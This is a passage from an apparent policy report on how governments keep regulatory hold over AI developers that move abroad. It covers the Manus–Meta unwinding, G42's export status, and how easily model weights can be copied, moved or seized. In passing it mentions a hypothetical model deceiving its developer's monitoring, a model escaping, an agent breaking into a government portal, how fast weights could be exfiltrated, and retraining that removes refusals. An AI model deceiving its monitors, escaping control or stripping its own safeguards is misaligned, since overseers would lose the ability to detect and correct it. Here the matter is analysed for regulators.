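| $100 million | Refusing pays if the chance of exclusion is below 17.5% | Refusing pays if the chance of exclusion is below 47.5% |

When compliance is cheap, a fine the Commission can collect is enough to deter refusal. In the first row, refusing saves Larkfield $10 million, so a one-in-six chance of paying a $60 million fine cancels the gain. When compliance costs $100 million, perhaps because outside testing delays a profitable release, the largest fine is too small, and the Commission also has to threaten Larkfield's access to the market.

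California would struggle to make evasion unprofitable even in the low-cost case. If complying there also cost $15 million and evading cost $5 million, the attorney general would have to prove ten violations a year and win the maximum penalty of $1 million for each to cancel the $10 million saving. Larkfield's engineers and offices in San Francisco give it a much stronger reason to obey than the penalties do.

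The calculation covers one year, but exclusion might last for several, which would make it a stronger threat than the table suggests. But the Commission may be least willing to exclude the most valuable models. If European hospitals and banks had come to depend on Larkfield's model, switching it off would hurt them immediately. When Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026, Austria responded by inviting the company to Europe. The threat of exclusion would be more credible against a developer whose customers could easily switch to a rival.

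### What exclusion leaves undone

Regulators can never exclude a company completely. Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement* cites Ofcom data showing that British use of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, has nearly doubled since the Online Safety Act took effect. Pornhub's owner says its traffic fell by 77% and that users have moved to sites that ignore the law. If the EU excluded Larkfield, some of the company's customers might likewise move to a less careful developer.

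Blocking a company's product can be good enough for some dangers, even if some people get around the block. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or mishandles personal data, keeping most Europeans away from it prevents most of the harm to them. But a block in Europe would not stop a model that had escaped in San Francisco, or a criminal using the model from another country, from attacking European computers. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal during internal research, so banning the company's products in Australia would not have prevented the break-in.

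Excluding Larkfield would also cut off much of the Commission's information. Larkfield would still have duties for models it had already sold in the EU, but it could develop new ones without sending the Commission documents, offering access or reporting incidents. With no European sales left to lose, it would have little reason to volunteer information. Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI chose to email the government, and a company that Australia had already banned might not have done so.

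Regulators can reduce this problem by making exclusion temporary and stating what the company must do to return, as South Korea did in effect with DeepSeek. Article 93 also lets the Commission restrict a model without withdrawing it. For example, the Commission could stop new sales but let existing customers keep their access, so that Larkfield would still have something to lose.

Legislators could also require companies to keep providing information after they stop selling in a market. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom send information notices to companies that used to provide a regulated service. A similar rule for AI could require Larkfield to keep reporting incidents involving any model it had sold in Europe, and perhaps successor models. If Larkfield still had European customers for other products, the Commission could threaten those sales. If it had none, it could ignore the notice,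 as 4chan ignored Ofcom's.

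## Whether a state can reach a company that has already left

Ofcom could not make 4chan pay because the forum had nothing in Britain to lose. China had much more leverage in 2026, when it ordered the American company Meta to give up Manus, an AI start-up that had already moved from China to Singapore. Meta complied, even though it had completed the purchase four months earlier. The case is the fullest test so far of whether a state can reach an AI company that has left.

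### How Manus left China

Manus sells an AI agent, a program that, with little supervision, carries out tasks such as writing code or researching a market. Its founders started the company in China in 2022 as Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology. Manus does not build its own model but runs its software on Western ones (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). It is therefore not a frontier developer, and California's safety duties and the EU's rules for the most capable models would not have applied to it.

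The agent came out in March 2025 and was an immediate success. The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment the next month, and US lawmakers questioned the deal because American rules restrict investment in Chinese AI. In July Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, where it re-incorporated its parent company. It also cut most of its Chinese workforce and stopped serving users in China.

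Crellin writes that the move let Manus get around both American investment rules and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. Gordon (2026) adds in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that a Singaporean company might have found it easier to buy advanced American chips. So Manus was doing roughly what Larkfield's board has in mind.

Gordon calls this "Singapore-washing" and doubts it works. TikTok set up its international headquarters in Singapore and still faced a ban in the United States. The clothing company Shein became Singaporean before a planned share sale in New York, but the sale had not taken place by April 2026.

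Manus also still had legal entities in Beijing and Wuhan in March 2026, after leaving China, according to FrenchWeb's *La Chine interdit de sortie de territoire les fondateurs de MANUS*.

### The sale to Meta and the exit ban

Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion or more. It said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China.

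Within two weeks, on 8 January 2026, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said that his ministry and others would examine whether the deal complied with laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders to Beijing. Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, both lived in Singapore by then, but they went. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could travel within China but not leave the country. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that neither had been charged. FrenchWeb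 describes the suspected breaches as mostly failures to report, which do not usually bring heavy penalties.

On 27 April the NDRC published a one-line statement that prohibited foreign investment in Manus and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. Meta said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution. The Chinese foreign ministry said the next day that the government reviews foreign investment and makes its decisions according to law.

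### How Meta and Manus separated

It was unclear how anyone could undo the deal, because Manus's employees had already joined Meta's AI team and early investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent, had received their money.

Meta began by barring Manus and its staff from its internal data systems at the beginning of June (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In an internal memo, Meta told its employees to move their existing Manus projects onto Meta's systems and not to start new ones. Manus's founders were then trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. By mid-June, a group of early investors planned to buy Manus for $2 billion.

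On 11 August, Manus warned some of its users that it would delete everything they had created since 29 December, the day Meta bought the company. *A Note to Our Users* (Manus, 2026) set the deletion for 23 and 24 August and let those users back up their data first and restore it afterwards. It attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" without naming them. China is the obvious candidate, but Manus no longer served users there and kept its data in the United States and Singapore, so privacy law elsewhere might also explain the deletion.

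Manus resumed independent operation on 1 September under Xiao, Ji and a third founder, Zhang Tao. Tencent and two investment firms, ZhenFund and HSG, had bought Meta's shares for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). All three buyers had owned part of Manus before Meta acquired it. The Standard's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Tencent had been in talks to become the largest shareholder.

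In October two more investment firms, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, led a new funding round of more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports the amount in Singapore dollars. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) says Manus had earlier hoped for a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta paid. If Manus got that valuation, the investors who bought the company back gained a lot from the order.

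The company's present legal home is harder to establish. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported in June that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In September iFeng's *Manus宣布正式恢复独立运营，创始人肖弘及团队留任* (2026) mentioned a change in the company that operates the service, but the new operator could be a Chinese company or a new one in Singapore.

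UDN's *Manus將恢復獨立營運 創辦人旅行禁令傳擬解禁*, citing the Financial Times, reported in August that the authorities were planning to lift the founders' exit ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. Regulators had also told Manus that its operations would not suffer after it separated from Meta. If they kept that promise, China reversed the company's sale to an American buyer but tolerated its earlier move to Singapore.

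### What gave China its hold

China's power over the founders probably mattered most. An exit ban takes effect at once and does not require a charge. Gordon notes that China routinely uses such bans on people it may investigate. Redwood Research identifies no similar American power over engineers. But China could use the ban only because Xiao and Ji came to Beijing. They might have stayed in Singapore, although founders with companies, colleagues or relatives in China would find it hard to ignore a summons indefinitely.

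China's claim over the technology helped justify intervention more than it helped enforce compliance. Chinese officials said that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, which gave them grounds for a review, but by then the code was abroad and many of the engineers worked for Meta. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) says the case raised the question of whether an AI team can itself be an export, and that no country has settled it.

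The companies in Beijing and Wuhan gave officials something to regulate inside China. The early investors mattered because they were able and willing to buy Manus back, and without a buyer Meta might have had to close the service. They had already taken their profits, so the order could not simply freeze their shares. It is unclear whether officials encouraged them to buy. Tencent does most of its business in China and has good reason to stay on good terms with the government, but the price was also attractive.

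Manus was incorporated in Singapore and had its headquarters, data and customers outside China, but this did not protect it. Singapore could have objected, but according to Caixin, it said the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns. This is discouraging for developers that hope their new home state will defend them.

Meta's reasons for complying are less certain. China already blocks Meta's consumer apps, so it could not threaten to exclude them. But Chinese exporters buy a great deal of advertising on those apps, and Meta may not have wanted to risk that income for a company it had owned for four months. It may also have been unwilling to leave two of its new executives stuck in China.

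### The legal basis and what China left unexplained

The order came from the office that runs China's security review of foreign investment. The NDRC cited "laws and regulations" but did not say which provision Meta had broken or what danger the deal posed. Crellin quotes an analyst, Lian Jye Su, who thinks China regards AI talent and capabilities as a core national security asset. That motive is plausible, but it is an outside analyst's interpretation.

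The change in the legal question between January and April is also puzzling. In January the commerce ministry asked whether technology and money had left China unlawfully. In April the NDRC prohibited a foreign investment. If the case had remained about what left China, the important event might have been the move to Singapore in July 2025, and the remedy might have been a penalty for moving without permission. To prohibit the investment, officials needed a reason to treat an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one as an investment in China. The subsidiaries in Beijing and Wuhan could be that reason, because the parent's buyer also acquired them. The NDRC did not say whether it relied on this.

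No court examined the order. Meta could have argued that the NDRC had no power over the sale of a company in Singapore, but it chose to separate from the company.

China describes this as an ordinary review. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites unnamed industry analysts who say that the same procedure applies to all cross-border investment and targets no country or company. A commerce ministry spokesman said the government supports companies that work across borders as long as they follow Chinese law. Both statements may be true, but nobody outside the government can check them because it has published no reasoning. Gordon suggests that Manus may not have been strategically important, and that officials may have acted because it had tried so openly to stop being Chinese.

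### What the case means for safety duties

China was controlling investment and technology, not enforcing safety rules. None of the reporting describes officials asking Manus for a risk assessment, testing its agent or demanding an incident report.

A foreign parent company probably gives little protection while the people who run the business remain within reach of the state it left. A government can also undo a completed sale if the buyer cooperates. The same pressure could presumably have produced documents, since a founder who cannot go home would probably hand over a test report in order to be allowed to leave.

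The Manus case does not show that a regulator could use such pressure to keep safety information coming. Everyone could see whether Meta had sold Manus, and the sale ended the matter, but safety reporting has to continue for years. Most regulators also cannot use this method. If a Larkfield director flew in from abroad for a meeting in San Francisco, California's attorney general could not stop her from leaving over a civil penalty under SB 53.

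The federal government has a closer equivalent, because it also reviews foreign purchases and has often blocked Chinese ones. Suppose Larkfield moved its parent to Singapore and then sold it to a foreign buyer. The buyer would also acquire the San Francisco subsidiary, giving American reviewers much the same link that China may have had in Beijing and Wuhan. They could try to stop the sale, but blocking it would not give them Larkfield's safety records.

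Undoing a deal can destroy information. Manus deleted eight months of some users' data, and only what those users had backed up was restored. If Manus's agent had caused harm during those months, the logs might have been deleted too. A safety regulator that learned of a forced separation would want to order the companies to preserve their records before they started deleting, although it would be hard to prove later that they had kept or deleted every copy.

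### Chinese developers with offshore parents

The order also affected companies that had never moved their staff out of China. Large Chinese technology companies often have a holding company abroad, which makes it easier to raise foreign money. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all have theirs in the Cayman Islands.

In spring 2026 China's securities regulator signalled that companies with foreign parents might find it harder to get approval to sell shares to the public. The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*, relaying a report in The Information, links the warning partly to the Manus sale. It names three companies that were considering registering directly in China:

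- StepFun, an AI developer, had begun to dissolve its foreign structure.
- Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was discussing a restructuring with lawyers while it raised money at a valuation of $18 billion.
- DeepRoute.ai was weighing the same move.

The process takes six to twelve months, so these reports describe the start of a possible change. Investors may also persuade a company to stop halfway, because a Chinese parent company could make it harder to raise money abroad.

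China's leverage here comes from controlling companies' access to money. Besides the warning about share sales, Bloomberg reported in April that Beijing was considering a rule requiring AI companies to get approval before taking American investment, and that Moonshot and ByteDance had received warnings. Reuters had not verified the plan. A company that already has enough money can avoid this pressure, but few developers have enough because they spend so much on computing.

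The return would probably change little for safety regulators abroad. These companies' engineers and records were already mostly in China, where the Data Security Law forbids giving data stored there to foreign authorities without approval. But the parent's papers, such as board minutes about a dangerous model, might also end up in China, and a foreign court could no longer ask the Cayman Islands for them. Chinese regulators could deal directly with the company at the top of the group instead of working through its subsidiaries.

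Gordon thinks some founders may respond instead by setting up abroad from the beginning, so that there is no Chinese company to leave and no move for officials to notice.

### G42 and the meaning of "U.S. company"

The United States has used chips to put similar pressure on G42, a state-backed AI company in the United Arab Emirates that was never American. G42 is building very large data centres, and Core42 is its cloud business. In July 2026 BIS, the US export control agency, relaxed its rules for the Emirates but kept a licence requirement for advanced chips. It exempted the Emirati government, eight companies headquartered in the United States, and G42 and Core42.

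Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) reports that the exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days, after which the two must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval to keep their status. The 270 days end on 6 April 2027.

BIS did not define "US company". Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), uses the phrase only in the introductory explanation. The binding part provides that the authorisation expires on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and does not mention becoming a US company. On a strict reading, G42 could become a US company and still lose its exemption if BIS issued no notice. Its lawyers would presumably want a written promise before the company changed anything.

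The phrase could mean at least four things:

- **Incorporation:** G42 registers its parent in a state such as Delaware. This is the cheapest option and would change little about who runs the company.
- **Headquarters:** G42 moves its senior management to the United States. BIS describes the eight exempt American companies as "U.S.-headquartered", so it may have meant the same here, but then it is odd that it used a different phrase.
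- **Ownership:** an American company buys a majority of the shares. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale.
- **Separate control:** G42 puts its most sensitive business under an American board and keeps the rest.

The existing export rules do not settle the matter because they use different tests for whether a company is foreign. They define a foreign person partly by where it is incorporated, but the November exception for chips sent to Singapore depends on where a company is headquartered, as Morrison Foerster explains. If G42 registered its parent in Delaware and ran it from Abu Dhabi, it would look American under the first test and foreign under the second.

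American export lawyers told EnterpriseAM, a business news service, that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how seriously to take it. Officials may have wanted a set date to check whether chips were being diverted to China, or something to trade in wider negotiations with the Emirates. They may also have wanted a stake in G42, since the administration has already taken one in the chipmaker Intel. BIS did not answer EnterpriseAM's questions, and G42 said only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements.

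G42 could lose some business if it became an American company. It offers governments in the Middle East and Africa computing that they can control as if they owned it. Those customers might worry, as Langdock's did in Germany, that American investigators could get their data with a warrant. The Emirates also have some bargaining power because they invest heavily in American AI companies and because Microsoft, which has influence in Washington, owns shares in G42.

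G42 and Core42 can also apply for renewed approval as Emirati companies, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule lists the applicant's compliance record and US security and foreign policy interests among the considerations, but does not mention the safety of AI models.

BIS could add regular safety reports to its conditions for approving chip exports to G42. G42 would have a strong reason to comply, because it cannot build its data centres without American chips. Becoming a US company would do less for safety, since a Delaware registration alone would not bring G42 under California's or New York's law.

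### How the three holds compare

| | Manus | Moonshot AI and StepFun | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State applying pressure | China | China | United States |
| Parent company's home at the time | Singapore | Offshore | United Arab Emirates |
| What the state wanted | An end to Meta's ownership | Registration in China | A US company, or a new application |
| Main hold | Founders in Beijing, helped by local subsidiaries and Chinese investors | Approval to sell shares, and perhaps to take US money | Licence-free access to advanced chips |
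| How a company could escape it | Keep its key people out of China | Raise enough money elsewhere | Find equally good chips elsewhere |
| Result | Meta sold Manus | StepFun had started to restructure; Moonshot was taking advice | Undecided until April 2027 |
| Safety duties involved | None | None | None |

China's power over Manus came from the company's past in the country, and that kind of power weakens with time. If the founders had waited five years before selling, they might have closed the Chinese subsidiaries, replaced the original code and stopped travelling to Beijing. A government that relies on a company's history therefore has to act early. China opened its review of Manus only after the company had been gone for about six months.

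Control over chips gives a government more lasting leverage because a developer needs new ones every few years, wherever it was founded. But only the United States and a few allies control the supply. California's only comparable leverage over Larkfield is the engineers in San Francisco.

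## How model weights differ from other corporate assets

When Meta sold Manus back to its early investors, anyone could check who owned the company afterwards. The weights of a frontier model can cost as much to produce as a factory, but almost nothing to copy. If a government ordered a company to give back model weights, nobody could be sure the company had not kept a copy.

| Asset | Can the company copy it? | How fast can it move? | Does the sender keep a copy? | Does a public register show the owner? | Can a state get it back? |
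|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Only by building another | Months or years | No | Usually, for the land | It can seize the site before the machines leave |
| Patent | No; each country grants a single right | As soon as the parties sign | No | Yes, if the new owner records the transfer | A court in the country that granted it can order its return |
| Customer database | Yes | Minutes or hours | Yes, unless it deletes it | No | Not reliably |
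| Source code | Yes | Seconds or minutes | Yes, unless it deletes it | Rarely | Not reliably |
| Model weights | Yes | Minutes or days | Yes, unless it deletes them | No | Not reliably, and never once they are public |

A patent is easy for a government to control because it exists only as a right the government grants. Larkfield could quickly assign its American patents to a foreign parent, but they would still apply only in the United States, and American courts would decide whether they were valid.

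Customer databases and source code are more like weights, since all three are files. But a customer database goes out of date, and source code usually needs programmers who understand it. Weights keep working for anyone who has the right software and enough computing power. If the engineers in San Francisco stopped cooperating with Larkfield's new parent, the parent's copy of the model would still answer questions as well as before.

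### How long a transfer takes

Most leading developers do not publish the size of their models, but the French company Mistral does. Its Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which the company rounds to one trillion. At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. The time needed to send them is

time in seconds = 8.4 × 10¹² ÷ speed in bits per second.

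| Speed of the connection | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second, typical of home broadband | 23 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second, ordinary for a data centre | 14 minutes |

These times are best cases, since real connections rarely run at full speed. Using two bytes for each parameter would double the times, and compressing each one to half a byte would halve them. The weights also fit on a portable drive that an employee could carry through an airport.

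Some developers limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold their weights. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025 to protect against theft. They work because weights are much bigger than most data that legitimately leaves those computers, such as answers to users. If Larkfield capped unapproved traffic at 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about four months to take 1.05 terabytes, giving security staff a long time to notice.

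A cap does not slow a transfer the company wants to make, because the company can lift it. A cap would help a government stop a move only if someone outside the company controlled it. For example, a law could require the cloud provider to set the cap and report any request to change it. But a company with European customers may already keep copies of the weights in Europe to give those customers faster answers, in which case the weights will have left the country long before the parent company does.

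### An owner, a copy, a key and a computer in four countries

A company can also divide control of a single model between countries. Suppose Larkfield's parent moves to Singapore and owns the model there. It keeps an encrypted backup in Ireland, a Swiss subsidiary holds the decryption keys, and the computers that run the model for users are in the United States.

| What is there | What an order there could achieve | How it could fall short |
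|---|---|---|
| Owner, in Singapore | Make the directors delete the model, hand it over or stop selling it everywhere | The directors may refuse, or staff abroad may ignore them |
| Stored copy, in Ireland | Let police seize the disks | Police cannot read the disks without the keys, and other copies survive |
| Keys, in Switzerland | Make the subsidiary hand over the keys or destroy them | Someone may have copied the keys or already decrypted the weights |
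| Computers, in the United States | Make the data centre switch the model off, which stops the service at once | Larkfield can start again elsewhere with another copy |

An order against the owner has the widest effect, because the directors can instruct staff in every country. It would also be the hardest order for California or the European Commission to enforce after the move.

Controlling the encryption keys doesn't guarantee control of the weights. Destroying the only key makes every copy encrypted with it useless, but a typical key is 32 bytes long, short enough to copy onto a slip of paper. Computers also have to decrypt the weights to run the model. If Swiss officials destroyed the key at noon, a server in California that had loaded the model that morning could keep running it until someone restarted the server.

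A judge in San Francisco can order a company before the court to delete a copy of the model in Dublin, but cannot send an officer there to delete it. If officials in all four countries acted on the same day, they could probably shut the model down, but they would need Larkfield to tell them where every copy was.

### Seizure and deletion

Seizing one copy of a model's weights does not affect the others, whereas seizing a factory's only production line stops production. If the Irish police seized Larkfield's backup disks, the copy running in California would keep answering users.

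A seized copy can still be good evidence. Investigators can calculate its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the model the company claims to be using. If the hashes match, the files are the same. But no similar test can show that a company has no copies left.

To confirm that Larkfield had deleted a model, an auditor would have to search its servers, backups, cloud accounts and employees' laptops, along with those of any partner that had received a copy. The auditor would also have to look for altered versions, because one more day of training would give the model a different hash but leave its abilities nearly the same. Users of Manus had a similar problem in August 2026, when they could see that their files were gone from the service but not whether anyone had kept copies.

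At best, a regulator can usually get a sworn statement, with penalties for lying, and perhaps have someone witness the destruction of the disks and keys. The statement is more reliable if the person who signed it lives in the regulator's country.

The US Federal Trade Commission has had to rely on companies' word that they have deleted their models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a California company whose photo app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the resulting models and confirm in writing that it had done so. The commission obtained similar terms in 2022 from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from children, and in 2023 from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters.

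All three companies had staff and assets in the United States, so the commission could have punished them if a hidden copy had come to light. Their models were also worth far less than a frontier model, so they had less reason to hide one. The cases concerned the misuse of personal data, and the commission has not used such an order against a frontier model on safety grounds.

Copyright owners have not always insisted on model deletion. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy pirated copies of their books, but the settlement did not require it to delete any models.

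### Why released weights cannot be recalled

Mistral had full control of Mistral Large 4 for about three weeks. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the company opened a preview on 6 October 2026, which people could use only through its interface. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model further during the preview. The company could also have withdrawn the model from everyone during that time. On 29 October it put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

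If a French court now ordered Mistral to withdraw the model, the company could take down the page on Hugging Face and stop running its own copies. Copies that other people had already downloaded would still work. The European Commission's power to have a model recalled would have the same limit, even though Mistral is a French company within its jurisdiction.

The licence lets businesses train the model further and use it commercially, but they need separate permission from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. Mistral could sue a cloud company that broke this rule, but could do very little about an anonymous user.

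Improvements to Mistral's safeguards will not reach copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Mistral says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. Mistral also acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to refuse less often, and does not have to tell anyone.

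### Hardware as a point of control

Weights are useless without computers that can run them. News.at points out that every example in Mistral's documentation for the model uses eight graphics processors. The model has 128 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only four of them plus a shared one at each step, so only about 52 billion parameters are active. But the next step may need different experts, so the computers normally keep all the weights in memory. Divided among eight processors, the 1.05 terabytes of weights come to about 131 gigabytes each, close to the 141-gigabyte limit of Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip.

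A university, a medium-sized business or a well-funded criminal group can afford to buy or rent eight of these processors, but serving millions of customers takes many thousands. Controlling hardware is therefore a good way to stop a developer from rebuilding its business abroad around copied weights, but a poor way to stop a small group from using them.

The United States has the most to gain from this kind of control. Redwood Research says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of computing to frontier developers, have almost all of their AI data centres there. It found no good estimates of where every frontier developer's computing takes place, so the exact US share is uncertain. If that share is as high as it appears, American officials could interrupt most leading developers' work by giving orders to a few companies.

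The White House also plans to have AI chips report their location, and Nvidia has built the technology to do it. This would help officials notice if a developer moved its chips, but a chip's location does not reveal which model it is running. A cloud provider knows who its customer is and how many processors they rent, but may know little else. An order to stop running Larkfield's model would be easy to follow if Larkfield rented the computers in its own name, and much harder if an unknown company in another country had rented them to run a copy of the weights.

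Hardware gives less enforcement power to countries without large data centres. If Larkfield serves its Australian users from California, Australian officials have no local servers to switch off and would have to block the service instead.

### Moving abilities without moving weights

A model's abilities can also cross a border without its weights, through distillation. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. They spent less than $600 and found that Alpaca behaved much like the OpenAI model in simple tests. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done something similar with OpenAI's models.

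Limits on outgoing data are unlikely to prevent this. A million answers of a thousand words each take up about 6 gigabytes, less than 1% of the size of Mistral's weights, and AI companies routinely send answers to their customers. The developer has to look for suspicious patterns of use, such as thousands of accounts asking similar questions.

Larkfield could leave the original weights in San Francisco and supply its new parent with a model through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. The parent would need its own computers, and the new model would probably be weaker than the original, especially at difficult tasks. The US government could try to stop the transfer by treating those answers as exports, which is the disputed theory behind its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

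### What an inspector can learn from weights

Even if Larkfield gave California a full copy of the deceptive model, an inspector would need to query the live service and read the company's records, because each source provides different information.

| Source | What an inspector can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's size and design, whether two copies match, and how the model behaves in private tests or after more training | What the model has done before and what the staff knew about it |
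| Querying the live service | How the model responds to users, including the effect of any filters around it | Whether the company has connected its usual model, and how the model acts in situations that nobody has tried |
| Training records | The data and computing power that went into the model, earlier test results and the company's decisions | Whether the records are complete, and how the model behaves now |

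An inspector who has the weights can run tests that the developer cannot watch, and can retrain the model to find abilities it normally refuses to use. Researchers can also study the calculations inside a model for signs of deception, though not yet reliably. But many developers use filters, separate from the weights, to catch dangerous requests. An inspector who tested only the weights might therefore think the service more dangerous than it is.

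Using a model normally leaves its weights unchanged, so when Larkfield's model deceived the company's monitoring, the incident left a trace in the logs but not in the weights. The inspector could try to make the model repeat the deception, but without the logs would not know what task it had been given, what tools it had or how many times it had succeeded. The weights are therefore a poor substitute for the safety records that Larkfield sent abroad.

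The weights may not even show which laws apply. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations depends on how much computing went into training, which engineers often estimate with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training data.

Tokens are short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words. With 52 billion active parameters, Mistral Large 4 would reach the EU's threshold if it were trained on about 32 trillion tokens, or somewhat fewer once its later training is included. An inspector could work out the number of parameters from the weights but would need Mistral's records for the number of tokens. According to news.at, Mistral's documents do not make clear how the model is classified.

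Weights also don't show where a company trained a model, which was a problem for Getty Images in an English lawsuit. Getty, a photo agency, said Stability AI had used its pictures without permission to train Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images. Getty suspected that some of the copying had happened in the UK, because some of Stability's staff worked there. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that the complicated training process and Stability's limited records made it hard to establish what had happened where. At the trial, Stability's witnesses said all the training had taken place on cloud servers outside the UK, and Getty dropped that part of its case.

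### Whether weights contain copies of other people's work

The rest of Getty's case depended on whether model weights legally count as containing copies of someone's work. If they do, a court may be able to act against the weights whenever they enter its territory. Otherwise, the owner of the work may have to sue in the country where the training took place.

In the High Court case *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty argued that Stability had brought an unlawful copy into the UK. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Getty had to prove that Stability had imported or dealt in the model there, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or should have known this. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that the weights were not an infringing copy because they were the product of patterns learned in training and did not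 store any of Getty's pictures. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes her as saying that Getty might still have a case about the training in the place where it happened. Getty is also suing Stability in the United States.

The ruling leaves English courts with little reason to act on weights abroad. Pinsent Masons concludes that a developer can avoid UK copyright law by training elsewhere, if the finished model does not store or reproduce the works it was trained on.

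Smith allowed Getty to appeal. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* quotes her calling the question "both novel and important", since no court had considered it before. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Even if Getty won, Stability might be able to avoid the ruling. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the UK only when someone downloads them. When people use the web version, the weights stay on servers abroad and presumably are not imported. A developer could respond by giving British customers only remote access, as most frontier developers already do.

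A court in Munich took a different view of weights a week after Smith's judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued an Irish and an American OpenAI company because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the judges held that memorising lyrics in a model counts as reproducing them. An exception in German law covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself.

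The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). CMS explains that OpenAI could not avoid liability by showing that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread over many parameters, because the model could still produce them in recognisable form. The court granted GEMA an injunction, damages and a right to information. OpenAI appealed, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected it to challenge the finding about memorisation. The case still had no final decision in July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*.

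The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* says the Munich ruling directly contradicts the English one. Their reasoning does conflict, but the courts also had different evidence. The German judges had seen a model repeat lyrics in answer to simple requests, whereas Smith found that the image model stored none of the pictures. An English court might treat a model that reliably repeated a protected text less favourably. American judges have not settled whether weights are copies either. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by authors, the judge did not decide that question and considered memorisation only as a possible threat to book sales.

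If the Munich ruling stands, a German court could order a company to stop making or keeping copies of such a model in Germany. It would have a weaker legal basis for an order covering a copy in Singapore, because copyright law applies country by country. The Irish OpenAI company would be the easier one to pursue, since EU countries generally enforce each other's civil judgments.

In July 2026 the same court did rule on conduct outside Germany. Suno, an American AI music company, had trained its model in the United States on songs it had copied from YouTube by bypassing a technical lock. DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO* reproduces the court's statement that GEMA had valid claims over both the copying in the United States and the copying in the model in Germany. The judges also considered American law and rejected Suno's fair use defence, partly because the company had bypassed the lock and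 used the songs commercially.

The court could do this because of a special German rule for organisations like GEMA. dpa-AFX's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung* explains that, as the judges read the rule, such an organisation can sue where one infringement happened and include others from elsewhere. A safety regulator could not use this rule. The ruling was not final, and if Suno refused to obey it in the United States, GEMA would probably need an American court to enforce it.

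Courts may be able to avoid deciding what weights contain by looking only at the answers that reach users. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. If the judges agree, a European court could act on what the model sends to Europe even if the weights are stored elsewhere. This approach would work for news articles copied without permission, but not for most safety duties.

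### Trade secrets

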